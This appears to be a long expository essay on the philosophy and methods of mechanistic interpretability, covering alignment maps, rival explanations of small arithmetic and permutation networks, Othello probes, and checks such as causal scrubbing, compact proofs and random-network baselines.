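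If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). An experimenter who swaps only the horizontal coordinate from Thursday into Monday gets (−0.90, 0), which is halfway between Thursday and Friday. No single direction encodes the day, but the circle lies in a plane, so a linear map that swaps both coordinates transfers the day correctly.

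The circles therefore refute the assumption that every variable has one direction, but not the broader hypothesis that allows flat subspaces. Sutter and colleagues cite Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn for a similar point, that linearity concerns how features add and scale, not how many dimensions they have. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes the circle itself, using prompts that express doubt between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If the ring is a continuous scale, one might expect doubt between Monday and Wednesday to produce something close to Tuesday, which prompts that name one day at a time can't test.

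### Only simple maps

Researchers could allow any map, linear or not, but prefer simpler ones, because an elaborate map can carry out the algorithm itself, as the maps on random networks did. This preference would count against those maps without ruling out a fairly simple non-linear one, such as a map that decodes an onion representation.

It is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, a problem Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. They point out that researchers had the same argument about probes, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers, while a weak one can miss information that is there. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise, and others proposed measuring its complexity directly, but researchers never agreed on an answer.

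One of these proposals compares maps by description length, which is the length of the map plus the length of a list of its mistakes. A lookup table for 10,000 yes-or-no trials takes about 10,000 bits, so it is no shorter than a list of the results. A rotation of 16 units has 120 adjustable angles however many trials there are. But the non-linear maps in the experiments also have a fixed size, so with enough trials, a large map that makes no errors will have a shorter total description than a small one that makes some, even on a network that has learned nothing.

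Simplicity is also hard to define without begging the question. Chalmers declined to use the "unnaturalness" of its states as a reason to reject Putnam's mapping, because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states. Similarly, a map that looks contorted when we describe it in terms of units may be very simple in other coordinates.

Comparing scores with those on a random network is more useful than setting an absolute limit. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, so its score is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, so the model must have changed in a way that made the variable easier to reach. This doesn't prove that the model uses the variable as the algorithm specifies.

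### Only maps that work on new inputs

A map that merely records the right answers should fail on inputs that were not used to build it. Requiring candidates to work on such inputs assumes nothing about the network's geometry, and follows from the usual principle that an explanation should predict new cases.

How many maps a test on new inputs excludes depends on how much those inputs differ from the training data. The maps that scored 100% on random Pythia models had passed a test on ordinary held-out examples. But when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on entirely different names, the learned map failed, apparently because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

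This makes generalisation the most promising of the restrictions, but someone has to think of changing the names. Failing the test also doesn't always rule out a map, because a network might use a special mechanism for common names, and a map that describes this mechanism correctly would fail on rare ones.

Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give a further reason to test a map on cases that had no influence on it. In their example, Sofia thinks A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, so his experiment doesn't count. If she accepts only experiments that leave A unchanged, her prediction can't fail, even if B causes A.

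Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule for matching real actions to a model's interventions is circular in this way if it meets four conditions that each seem reasonable. Under a circular rule, every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every experiment. They examine five rules that avoid this circularity and conclude that an experiment can refute a causal model only given assumptions about which actions count as which interventions.

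Sutter and colleagues cite this work among the counterarguments to criticism of causal abstraction, because it supports the view that whether a swap is misleading depends on one's definition of causality. But it predates their theorem, and if anything the two results reinforce each other. An alignment map determines which change to the network counts as "setting L to false", and the search adjusts the map until that change has the predicted effect. This is close to what Sofia does, and researchers can avoid her mistake by keeping the map unchanged while they test it on new swaps that could prove it wrong.

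### Templates from linguistics

Theories about a network's subject matter could also limit the candidates. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a position paper on language models, argues that the space of possible alignment maps is still essentially unconstrained, which makes causal claims harder to reproduce and generalise. It recommends taking templates from linguistic theory, and gives case studies from phonology (the study of speech sounds) and morphology (the study of word structure).

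For example, phonologists hold that the two sounds in each of the English pairs p/b, t/d and k/g differ in the same feature, voicing. A template could therefore require one variable in the network to account for all three differences. A map that turns p into b but doesn't turn t into d would fail, even if it scored well on the words its designers tested.

Such a template has the advantage that the evidence for it comes from human languages, not from the network. Darwin's critics wanted the same kind of independent evidence for gemmules. Researchers could also refute the requirement by finding that no map satisfying it works.

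But a model trained on text need not organise language as linguists do. It is trained to predict the next token, and it may do this with categories that no linguist has proposed. A template would then exclude the right explanation before anyone had tested it. If a weaker explanation fitted the template reasonably well, researchers would probably accept it, since it would agree with both the network's behaviour and an established theory.

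Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use linear maps when they have reason to think the features they want are linear, and otherwise to investigate the trade-off between a map's complexity and its accuracy. For the recurrent networks, researchers had a reason to give up linear maps because someone thought of the onion representation.

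## Explanations of fully accessible networks that were later replaced

Stanford's argument rests on a record of past failures, and interpretability now has a short record of its own. Unlike Darwin, interpretability researchers had full access to the networks they studied from the start, so when someone later found a better explanation, the earlier work had lacked an idea or an analysis. The best documented cases involve small networks that do arithmetic.

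### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock face, so 8 + 6 is 2 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those pairs, and started to get the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

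The weights turned out to be full of periodic patterns. The network turns each number into an angle. With modulus $P$ and a whole number $k$, called the frequency, the number $a$ gets the angle $wa$, where $w=2\pi k/P$, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. It then uses two identities from school trigonometry to add the angles:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
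$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. A single frequency would not separate the correct answer clearly from the others, because with $k=1$ its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which all peak at the correct answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

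Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this. Their formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the outputs seriously harmed the network's performance, while deleting everything else reduced its error measure by 70%. They wrote that they could "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. In the same month, *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derived the weights of a different adding network analytically and claimed "complete interpretability" for it.

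### The Clock and the Pizza

Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a second, previously unreported algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle, but they differ in what they do next.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with $k=1$, each step around the circle is 72°, so 3 sits at 216° and 4 at 288°. The Clock adds these angles to get 504°, which is the same direction as 144°, the position of 2. The Pizza instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies inside the circle at about (−0.25, −0.77), in the direction 252°. Doubling this angle gives 504°, the direction of the right answer.

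The same method works for every pair with this sum. The midpoint of 0 and 2 lies at 72°, directly opposite 252°, and doubling 72° also gives 144°. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to compute which line the midpoint is on.

Doubling an angle might seem to need multiplication too, but a network can get close with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$. For 3 + 4, this shortcut gives the answer 2 a score of 0.63, and no other answer gets more than 0.21. With exact doubling, the Pizza's score for a candidate $c$ is

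$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, 3 + 4 or 0 + 2 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Pizza, 3 + 4 | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.65 |
| Pizza, 0 + 2 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

Both algorithms give 2 as the answer each time, but the Pizza does so by a smaller margin when the inputs are far apart. Modulo 12, it fails completely for 1 and 7 because they are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. The networks avoid this failure by using several circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order.

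Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that add modulo 59. One was an ordinary one-layer transformer. In the other, they held the attention mechanism constant, which normally makes it easy for a transformer to multiply. The ordinary network behaved like a Clock. In the altered one, the score of the correct answer depended on the distance between the inputs, as the Pizza predicts. When they isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the altered network's outputs, and the Clock formula about 75%.

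The Pizza is a real rival to the Clock, since the two make different predictions about the outputs. It overturned the natural assumption that a network with numbers arranged in a circle must be adding angles. It didn't overturn the explanation of the earlier network, because Zhong and colleagues agree that ordinary transformers like that one run the Clock. But they also found a Pizza in a wide transformer with normal attention, so the architecture alone doesn't show which algorithm a network runs.

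There are probably more algorithms to find. Only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves. Those networks got every test sum right, but Zhong and colleagues left the study of their algorithms for later work.

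### Multiplying permutations with matrices

Modular addition is an example of a finite group, a finite set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, where every combination can be undone. Another example is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that would work for any finite group. The network represents each element $a$ by a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices does the same thing as combining elements. For a candidate answer $c$, it computes

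$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, undoing it cancels the effect of $a$ and $b$, leaving the matrix that changes nothing, and this has the largest possible trace. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace comes out as $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The Clock is therefore a special case.

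They trained a network with one hidden layer on the 120 rearrangements and found that two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variance in its outputs. One kind records only whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps, and the other, the "standard" representation, records the rearrangement itself in 4 × 4 matrices. Keeping only the part of the outputs that the algorithm predicted reduced the error measure by 70%. They then checked networks for seven groups and two architectures, and concluded that all the networks used the algorithm.

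The explanation was weakest on how the network multiplies matrices. The network's only non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero, and Chughtai and colleagues did not work out in general how that step yields a product. The product $\rho(ab)$ accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons that dealt with the standard representation. The two inputs separately accounted for most of the rest, and the researchers suggested that the remaining 12.1% was a by-product of the multiplication. The 84.8% is also less reassuring given Zhong and colleagues' finding that the Clock formula explained about 75% of the outputs of a network that wasn't running the Clock.

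### Sorting permutations into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained their own networks on this set-up, with five and six objects, and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that a typical neuron took only a few distinct values before the network set its negative values to zero. Each value corresponded to a coset, which in the simplest case is the set of all rearrangements that move one particular object to one particular place.

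Suppose a neuron checks whether two rearrangements, done one after the other, move object 1 to place 5. The first moves object 1 to some intermediate place, and the second moves whatever is in some place to place 5. Together they move object 1 to place 5 only if those two places are the same. If places 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron can compare the two places by subtracting the second one's value from the first one's. If both are place 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If the first is place 2 and the second is place 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, and the network can rule out every answer that moves object 1 to place 5. Another neuron with the signs reversed detects negative differences. With enough neurons of this kind, the network can rule out all but one answer.

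No step in this procedure multiplies matrices, and Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network did so, except in the trivial odd-or-even case, where the matrices are single numbers. They also explained why the outputs had fitted the matrix account so well. For the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that the candidate and the correct answer put in the same place. Counting the cosets that both belong to gives the same number of matches, so the second algorithm would produce the same outputs that had supported the first.

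They tested the account thoroughly. They searched all 156 subgroups of the five-object group to find the best match for each neuron. In 126 of 128 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit any coset left the accuracy unchanged. The account also implied, surprisingly, that a neuron should work even better if it output the absolute value of its sum, since it would no longer miss the negative results. They tested this too, and the error fell. After these experiments, they were confident that they understood the mechanism.

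The two accounts disagree about whether the network multiplies matrices, and on that question they are rivals in the sense Stanford's argument requires. Both concerned networks with the same task and design, though not the same trained weights, and both fitted the output evidence. Chughtai and colleagues could have drawn the same histograms of neuron values in February 2023 if they had thought to sort the values by coset.

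### The structure both accounts missed

The coset account lasted ten months before Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, that both it and the matrix account were incomplete. The coset account specifies when a neuron's sum should be zero but little about the other cases. A neuron with sums of 4, 0.01, 0, −0.01 and −4 would satisfy it, yet would barely distinguish the three middle cases. The account also constrains the output weights only loosely. The matrix account treats the crucial non-linear step as a black box.

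Wu and colleagues found that the network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices merely shuffle among themselves. For five objects these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object. The network has a neuron for every pair of them, so at least 25 in all, and each neuron responds to a difference between two values, as in the coset example. The new part is how all the neurons fit together. If the five values are $v_1,\dots,v_5$, and the vectors have length one, their formula simplifies to

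$$\text{score}=C-\frac{5}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\max\big(0,\;v_{m(i)}-v_i\big)$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $m$ is the rearrangement that remains after undoing both inputs from the candidate answer. If the candidate is right, $m$ moves nothing and there is no penalty. With the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, $C$ is 10, so the right answer scores 10. A candidate scores 7.5 if $m$ swaps the first two objects, and −5 if $m$ reverses the order of all five.

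This explains how the network gets the effect of a matrix product from a non-linear step that only removes negative numbers. It also solves a puzzle from the first study, where networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same dimension. The other one needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a proof that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right, using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 100 networks on the five-object group, and all were almost perfectly accurate. The coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Their own account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. But its average guarantee was only 50.4%, because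 it guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks.

The coset account could still be true despite the 0%. Wu and colleagues point out that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. More worryingly, when they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, the results still seemed to support it, so an explanation could apparently pass those tests without being true of the network.

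This account refines the two earlier ones. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a single input to a single neuron, the property they describe is equivalent to the matrix property and the coset property together. Every network they examined had both of those properties. The first two groups had each noticed something true, but neither had noticed how the neurons worked together.

Wu and colleagues say they understand only about half of their networks. In many of the rest, they found some pairs of vectors were missing or the neurons didn't all use the same five values. They suspect that a network with missing pairs approximates the full sum in some other way, but they haven't worked out how.

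### One algorithm for all of them?

By 2023, the modular addition networks seemed to use at least two algorithms, and the permutation networks a different one. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that all these algorithms are versions of one strategy.

The strategy resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone leaves many candidates, but only 10 fits both. The method is exact because 91 is 7 × 13. The networks also add modulo primes such as 59, which cannot be factored this way, so McCracken and colleagues replaced cosets with "approximate cosets", which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles.

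In a simplified case with modulus 7, a neuron of frequency 1 centred on 2 is active when $\cos(2\pi(x-2)/7)$ is positive, which is true for 1, 2 and 3. A neuron of frequency 2, also centred on 2, is active for 2, 5 and 6, because the higher frequency arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle. If both neurons are active, the answer must be 2. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They found the same growth in Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks.

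They compare the networks to a search algorithm, which can use different data structures and still be the same algorithm. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are different implementations of the same algorithm, and the new account replaces neither. To predict the size of a network's outputs, a researcher still needs to know which of the two it runs. The proposal does undercut the conclusion that the networks have nothing in common, which several groups had reached after studying the details for two years.

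It is hard to say which account is now accepted. McCracken and colleagues write that the coset study refuted the claim that all group networks use the matrix algorithm, but Wu and colleagues had already combined the coset and matrix accounts in a single explanation. Researchers also still use the original trigonometric description. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that image-generating models trained on modular addition encode pictures of numbers as periodic features and combine them using the same trigonometric identities.

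### "Mine" and "theirs" in Othello

In the arithmetic cases, the later groups mostly trained new networks. A study of the board game Othello avoids this complication because the second group reanalysed a network the first group had trained.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves. It learned to predict legal moves, although its training data contained only the names of squares and no picture of the board. To test whether it represented the board, they trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got about 20% of squares wrong at best, while non-linear probes got under 2% wrong. When the researchers used the non-linear probes to edit the activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. They concluded that the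 network represented the board non-linearly.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. With these labels, linear probes on the later layers got less than 1% of squares wrong.

The reason is simple in hindsight. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the useful fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move. Let $m$ be 1 for that player's discs ("mine") and −1 for the opponent's ("theirs"), and let $t$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when $m\times t=1$. A linear probe can read $m$ directly, but it can't multiply $m$ by $t$ to get the colour.

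Both accounts include a representation of the board, but they contradict each other about its format. This is the cleanest evidence for Stanford's worry, since the activations were the same and the first account had passed a causal test. It also shows a gap in the hypothesis space that the choice of alignment map doesn't cover. The first group had already allowed for more complicated maps but hadn't considered that they might be looking for the wrong variable. They missed the problem because the non-linear probe was powerful enough to compute the colour itself.

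### From neurons to features to weights

Researchers have also changed the basic unit of their explanations. Early work on image networks, such as Olah's study of the car detector, mostly explained single neurons. This approach was limited because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to try to recover those directions. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's researchers used one to split a layer of 512 neurons into thousands of features, many of which were easier to interpret than the neurons.

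But a list of features in the activations doesn't explain how the network computes one feature from another. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore decomposed the weights instead. They looked for simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any one input.

These changes are not clearly cases of a theory being refuted. An explanation in terms of features can be consistent with everything true in an explanation in terms of neurons, and nobody has shown that either features or weight components are the right units. Still, someone who in 2020 had listed every possible explanation in terms of single neurons would have left out all the later ones, just as the list of gates for the XOR network left out the counting explanation.

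### How far the record supports Stanford

The record shows that full access isn't enough to remove the problem. Researchers could inspect every weight of networks trained on tasks whose mathematics has been understood for a century or more, yet they published explanations that turned out to be incomplete or too general. Stander and colleagues also had access to every possible input, and they still warned that it is extremely hard to be confident about one's conclusions.

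These cases are too few to give a failure rate, and they are well known because somebody found something new. A group that re-examines a network and agrees with the published explanation has much less to write about. Stanford's choice of heredity as an example has a similar problem. There is also a bias in the other direction, because no second group has looked this closely at most published circuits, and an explanation that nobody has re-examined can't count as a success.

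The cases also differ widely in how strongly they support Stanford's argument. The Pizza algorithm was new, but it described different networks from those already explained. The coset account and the Othello relabelling contradicted earlier claims about networks of the same design, or about the same network. The accounts by Wu's and McCracken's groups mainly combined what others had found.

The speed of the corrections supports the argument from access. The Pizza account appeared five months after the Clock account, the coset account ten months after the matrix account, and the account that combined them another ten months later. The corresponding steps in the study of heredity took decades. The quick corrections also fit Godfrey-Smith and Forber's reply to Stanford that a community can find what its individual members miss. However, these networks are tiny and take little compute to retrain,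 and several groups of mathematically trained people worked on the tasks. An explanation of one behaviour in a large language model may never get that much attention.

Much of the earlier work survived, including the circles, the frequencies, and the finding that neurons in the permutation networks concentrate on the representations Chughtai and colleagues identified. Stanford replies to this kind of point that anyone can pick out the good parts of a theory afterwards. Here, though, there was some sign in advance of which parts would survive. Researchers had measured most of the surviving parts directly in the weights. The part that failed was the matrix multiplication, which they had inferred to connect those measurements but had not traced through the neurons.

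That is encouraging, but it would not have been a sufficient guide. Stander and colleagues did trace the neurons and test predictions unique to their account. But they lacked a description of how the neurons' contributions add up to an answer, and nothing in their results showed that it was missing.

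## Detecting that an explanation is missing something

Astronomers knew for over fifty years before general relativity that Newton's theory didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. They had no better theory, but they had measured the difference between the predicted orbit and the real one. Researchers with full access to a network can measure such differences far more thoroughly. They can compare an explanation with every activation, remove whatever the explanation doesn't cover, and see how the network performs without it. This might show them that they need a better explanation, even if they can't think of one.

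### The unexplained remainder

The most direct test splits a network's activations into a part that the explanation covers and a remainder. The experimenter deletes the remainder, runs the network on the explained part alone, and measures how much worse it performs.

Researchers often apply this test to sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a network's activations as accurately as they can from a few features at a time. In symbols,

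$$x=\sum_j z_j d_j+e$$

where $x$ is the set of activations, the $d_j$ are the directions of the features, most of the weights $z_j$ are zero, and $e$ is the error. People can often interpret the features, but not the error.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The autoencoders had 73,728 features for 2,304 activations, and with about 160 features active at a time they reproduced 85% of the activations' variance. The remaining 15% is larger than it sounds, because the error is typically about 39% as long as the activations' deviation from their average.

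Variance doesn't show whether the missing part affects the model's predictions, so researchers also measure the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct next token a lower probability. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual score, which compares the increase in loss from using the autoencoder's version of the activations with the increase from setting them all to zero. If the loss is normally 3.0 and rises to 3.3 with the autoencoder and 13.0 with zeros, the first increase is 3% of the second, so the autoencoder "recovers" 97% of the loss. This scale is generous because zeroing a whole layer raises the loss so much.

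In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstructions in place of those activations, its loss was what they would expect from a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, show where their explanations are incomplete. Each graph traces how features in a language model influence one another and the output on a single prompt. To build one, researchers first replace some of the model's components with features they can interpret. In one model, this replacement alone predicted the same next token as the original for about half of a varied set of prompts. The researchers then add the differences back as error terms, so that the output on the chosen prompt matches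 exactly. An error term has arrows leading out of it but none leading in, because it affects the output but its causes are unexplained. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

The error terms are good evidence that access lets people notice when an explanation is inadequate. They show the layer and word at which the explanation fails, but not what kind of thing is missing. A longer list of features might cover it, or part of the computation might not be a sum of features at all. Astronomers had the same difficulty with Mercury's orbit, and looked for another planet although they needed a new theory of gravity.

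The graphs also take as given which earlier words each attention head reads from, so they don't explain why a head reads one word and not another. This gap doesn't show up in the error terms, which only measure failures in what the method is meant to explain.

### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of a network implies that some changes to its activations shouldn't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that makes as many of those changes as possible at once. If the explanation gives an activation no role, the experimenter replaces it with its value on another input chosen at random. If the activation is supposed to represent a variable, the replacement comes from a random input on which that variable has the same value. If the explanation is right, the network should still perform as well as before.

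The small equality network shows how this can expose a gap. Its unit $h_1$ is positive when a is larger than b, and $h_2$ is positive when b is larger than a. Suppose a researcher has noticed only the first of these facts, and proposes that the network uses $h_1$ to detect that a and b differ, while $h_2$ does nothing. To scrub $h_2$, we give it the value it has on a random input, which is zero two thirds of the time:

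| Actual input | Effect of the random $h_2$ | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| a larger than b | None, because $h_1$ already registers the difference | 100% |
| a equal to b | Signals a difference that isn't there, a third of the time | 67% |
| a smaller than b | Misses the real difference, two thirds of the time | 33% |

The three cases are equally common, so accuracy falls from 100% to 67%. The researcher now knows that $h_2$ matters but not what it does. Scrubbing the both-equalities explanation leaves accuracy at 100%.

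Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the researchers' explanation, some attention heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and another checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The broad claims recovered between 88% and 93% of the loss. A more detailed version recovered 72%, but its loss was 1.22, higher than the 0.57 that a program would get by ignoring the string and always giving it a 26% chance of being balanced. The percentage was still high because 0% is defined as the loss from pairing the model's answers with strings at random, and a very confident model has a very high loss when its answers are paired that way.

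Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad explanation and making it more specific while watching the score. This is sensible because a sudden drop shows which added detail was wrong. However, a good score is weaker evidence for an explanation that rules out less. For example, the explanation that the whole network computes the answer gets a perfect score because it leaves the experimenter nothing to scrub.

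Redwood's researchers acknowledge that the test can't eliminate every incorrect explanation. It checks whether an activation groups the inputs in the same way as the proposed variable does, which is weaker than checking what the activation represents. The post *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* also objects that the test can't distinguish explanations that give the same output for every input. A reply to the post points out that this isn't generally true. Quicksort and mergesort, two methods of sorting a list, always give the same result. But if an explanation breaks quicksort into steps and assigns each step to a part of the network, it should fail the test on a network that runs mergesort. The test can't distinguish explanations that differ only in what happens within a step.

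An average score can also hide a rare failure. Asiaee proposes a way to look for such failures without distorting the score. Suppose a certain kind of swap makes up 1% of the intended tests, and a few early trials suggest that the explanation fails on it. The experimenter can draw half the remaining trials from that kind alone and half from the usual mixture. In 1,000 trials, about 505 will then be of that kind instead of 10, and each counts as about 0.02 of a trial in the final average. This makes it much easier to confirm a weakness, but the experimenter must first have seen or suspected it.

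### Proofs that use the explanation

Wu's group compared accounts of the permutation networks using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that covers every input. A good explanation should yield a proof that guarantees high accuracy and takes much less computation than trying every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it assesses an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

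The networks in the original study take four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each network has a single attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 10, 9, 3, 3, the 10 therefore receives about 77% of the attention, and the network outputs 10.

To turn this into a proof, the researchers set every part of the network that they couldn't explain to the value that would do the most harm. If the answer is still right, it must be right in the real network too. They compared proofs that relied on the explanation to different degrees, averaging over 151 trained networks:

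| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the paths through the network and check each exhaustively | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the paths work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the network, so its high guarantee isn't evidence for any explanation. The second takes about four million times less computation, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. This is strong evidence that the researchers divided the network up correctly. The third shows that they were missing something about how the paths work, or that they had to make assumptions that were too pessimistic.

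It is often hard to tell which. Suppose a network has 100 small unexplained effects, each of which raises or lowers the correct answer's score by 0.01. If their directions are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. In the worst case they all push the same way and the total is 1. If the correct answer normally leads by 0.5, these effects will almost never cause a mistake, but the proof has to allow for the worst case and so cannot rule one out. The study identifies the buildup of such errors from one component to the next as a central obstacle to the method.

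A proof that takes little compute and guarantees high accuracy is stronger evidence than a good score on a sample, because no untested input can overturn it. But the researchers have proved a fact about the network's accuracy, and someone with a different explanation might be able to prove the same fact with just as little compute.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

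Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has a similar problem, and propose a simple check. Researchers should apply their method to copies of the network with random weights and count how many of those copies score at least as well as the trained one. If $m$ out of $B$ random networks do, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{m+1}{B+1}$$

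With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%. To pass at the usual 5% threshold, the trained network has to beat all 20.

The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each layer, they trained a linear probe to tell from the activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from the random networks' results in any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, passed this test only in the middle layers.

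BERT may still store something about sentiment, since twenty networks make a coarse test and the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. But researchers who compared the probes only with guessing would have reported a discovery in every layer. Méloux and colleagues call the check "a very low bar".

Heap and colleagues made the same comparison for sparse autoencoders, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature based on texts that activated it, and they tested whether a language model could use the description to recognise which words activate the feature. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. When they replaced each word with fresh random noise, the scores were close to chance.

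The descriptions of the random networks weren't exactly wrong, since an untrained Pythia model did have one feature for the word "papers" and another for "trainers". Random weights can preserve information about the input word, so an autoencoder can find it even though the network has learned nothing. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and a measure of that range separated the trained networks from the random ones. The usual scores hadn't shown this difference, and the researchers had to think of a measure that would. High scores from searches with complex alignment maps call for the same caution, because those searches also succeeded on random networks.

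Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In some versions they fixed the autoencoder's feature directions at random values or kept them close to random starting points. In another they fixed the random weights that determine when each feature activates. These partly random autoencoders came close to fully trained ones on the standard measures, scoring 0.79 against 0.85 on explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on knowledge editing.

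The comparison is a little less damaging than it looks from those numbers. In the version that kept directions near their starting points, each direction could still turn by up to about 37°, enough to pick up a good deal of real structure. The trained features may well be meaningful, but we can't establish that from scores like these.

### Small remainders

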